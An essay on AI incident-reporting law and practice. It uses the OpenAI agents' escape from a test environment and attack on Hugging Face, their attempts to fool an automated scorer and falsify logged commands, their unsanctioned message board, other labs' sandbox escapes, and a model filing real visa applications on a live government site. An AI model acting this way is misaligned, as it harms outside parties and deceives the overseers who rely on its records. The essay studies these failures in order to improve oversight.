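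Like the Illinois audits, SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out most failures of content filters, such as a chatbot that talks one teenager through a method of suicide. The EU Act could cover that case because it includes deaths that an AI system indirectly led to, but the developer would first have to accept that the chatbot contributed to the death.

A separate California law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be a count rather than a rate, and it will exclude users whose distress the chatbot missed.

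A federal bill would go further on near misses. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have to tell the Department of Commerce within seven days if, for example, a model tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if the attempt fails. The bill concerns dangerous capabilities and security, so it would also do little about ordinary content harms.

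### Who found out about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers for the test, so the breach is poor evidence about how well content safeguards work. It is better evidence of how developers detect and investigate a serious failure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of these dates:

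| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
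| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done and a day to announce it, so a shorter legal deadline for reporting would have made little difference. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If the law had applied, that period would probably have started on 19 or 20 July, after the victim had already told the public.

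New York's law probably wouldn't have applied anyway. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold, and New York's definition is very similar. OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable under the AI Act but warns that future breaches may not be.

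#### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes unusually good access. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, interviewed nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

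In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's explanation of the attack, which was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues corrected this account. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, a problem that moving the answers somewhere safer would not have fixed.

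The investigation was still much narrower than one into an air crash. OpenAI set the period to investigate and agreed the seven questions with the researchers. The investigation did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would help. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the removals they mark. The researchers couldn't question the main model involved, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

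The evidence also had gaps. Unlike an airliner's flight recorder, which shows to the second when each control moved, the transcripts didn't show when individual actions took place, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded commands while testing ways to deceive the scorer. There was far too much text to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The other 5% or so of the agents had run on the same model, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them.

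An accident report would start with the questions that OpenAI excluded from scope, such as why no alarm reached the staff running the test for more than a week. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but an outsider should establish who saw those signals and what they did. The report would then make recommendations to named organisations, including other developers and regulators, and record whether those organisations followed them.

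Other developers had the same problem. After the breach, Anthropic searched its records and found that several of its models had also broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked into companies. Meta found similar cases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI Agents Covert Cooperation*. METR had already published a report in May on 44 incidents in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. As with United and TWA in 1974, people had seen the danger, but too few of those who needed the warning acted on it in time.

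#### Twenty visa applications

Public disclosure took much longer in another case. An Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic told the government and disclosed the episode publicly in October.

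The first applications therefore remained unknown to the public for at least four months, compared with less than two weeks for the attack on Hugging Face. They did much less damage than the attack, as the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. But a prompt report in May might have led someone to check whether the model could still reach the live form before it submitted more applications in August. Hoefer doesn't say when Anthropic first noticed the problem, so it is unclear whether the company was slow to detect it or slow to report it. A stricter reporting deadline would help only with slow reporting.

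The White House responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and an official is designing a way for them to do so. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report.

### Lawsuits, private conversations and copycats

Developers have some good reasons to be wary of fuller reporting. A frank account of a failure could be the main evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise writing as little as possible. Aviation has a workable compromise in which American courts can't admit the safety board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a claim for damages, but victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. GovAI recommends trying out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. That protection should cover the report and the company's analysis in it, but not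 the original conversation logs, which an injured user may need to prove a case. It should also exclude companies that hide a failure until a journalist finds it.

Privacy is harder to protect in incident records for chatbots than for aircraft, because the evidence may be a conversation about someone's illness or marriage. A public record rarely needs to include the conversation. It can describe the failure in one sentence, and the developer can store the original securely for investigators and set a date for deleting it. Removing the person's name isn't always enough, since a rare disease and a small town may together identify them, so someone should check each entry before publication.

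The most serious worry about publishing a jailbreak that still works is that people will copy it. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's developer first and publish the details after a fix or a set period, often 90 days. This practice suits hosted chatbots but works badly for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A public entry about a jailbreak for an open-weight model should describe the effect of the attack and permanently omit the wording.

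Attackers will also target the organisation that collects the reports. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A central collection of unpublished jailbreaks would be a far more attractive target, so the central record should hold only a reference number and a summary, and the developer should keep the wording of the attack.

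### A minimum incident record

A report under the RAISE Act needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). An official could learn from such a report that something went wrong, but not which safeguard failed or how often.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, argue that mandatory, voluntary and public reports should all follow one standard set of contents. For safeguards, the set could be fairly short. Here is how a developer might fill it in for the near miss with the bleach, with invented details:

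| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Household assistant, model 4.2, output filter 7 |
| Dates | Happened 3 March; detected 9 March; reported 10 March; repaired 14 March |
| How it came to light | A user's complaint |
| Event | The chatbot recommended mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner |
| Harm | None; the user read the label |
| Deliberate evasion | No |
| Safeguards | The model didn't refuse; the filter scored the answer 0.4, below its threshold of 0.7 |
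| Similar cases | Six more, found by searching stored conversations |
| Exposure | 2 million conversations about cleaning since this version's release |
| Cause | The filter's training data had no examples of household chemicals |
| Repair and re-test | New examples added; no failures in 500 test questions |
| Outside check | A reviewer at another organisation read the seven conversations |

The separate dates would resolve the question that the visa case leaves open. The score in the safeguards row shows that the filter checked the answer but misclassified it, which requires a different fix than if the filter had never run. The rows on similar cases and exposure together give a rate of at least 7 in 2 million.

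Developers could report serious harm to a regulator individually and send near misses in a batch every quarter, with the number of conversations in each category. They shouldn't have to report every near miss within three days, because officials would receive too many reports of minor failures such as rude jokes. Users and employees should also be able to file records, since a developer may not notice its own failure. The regulator could publish every entry once the problem is fixed, leaving out personal details and the wording of attacks.

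New York could try this without another law. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the state's new office can write rules and require follow-up reports after an incident. The office could use these powers to ask for the missing fields, but only for the few events the Act covers.
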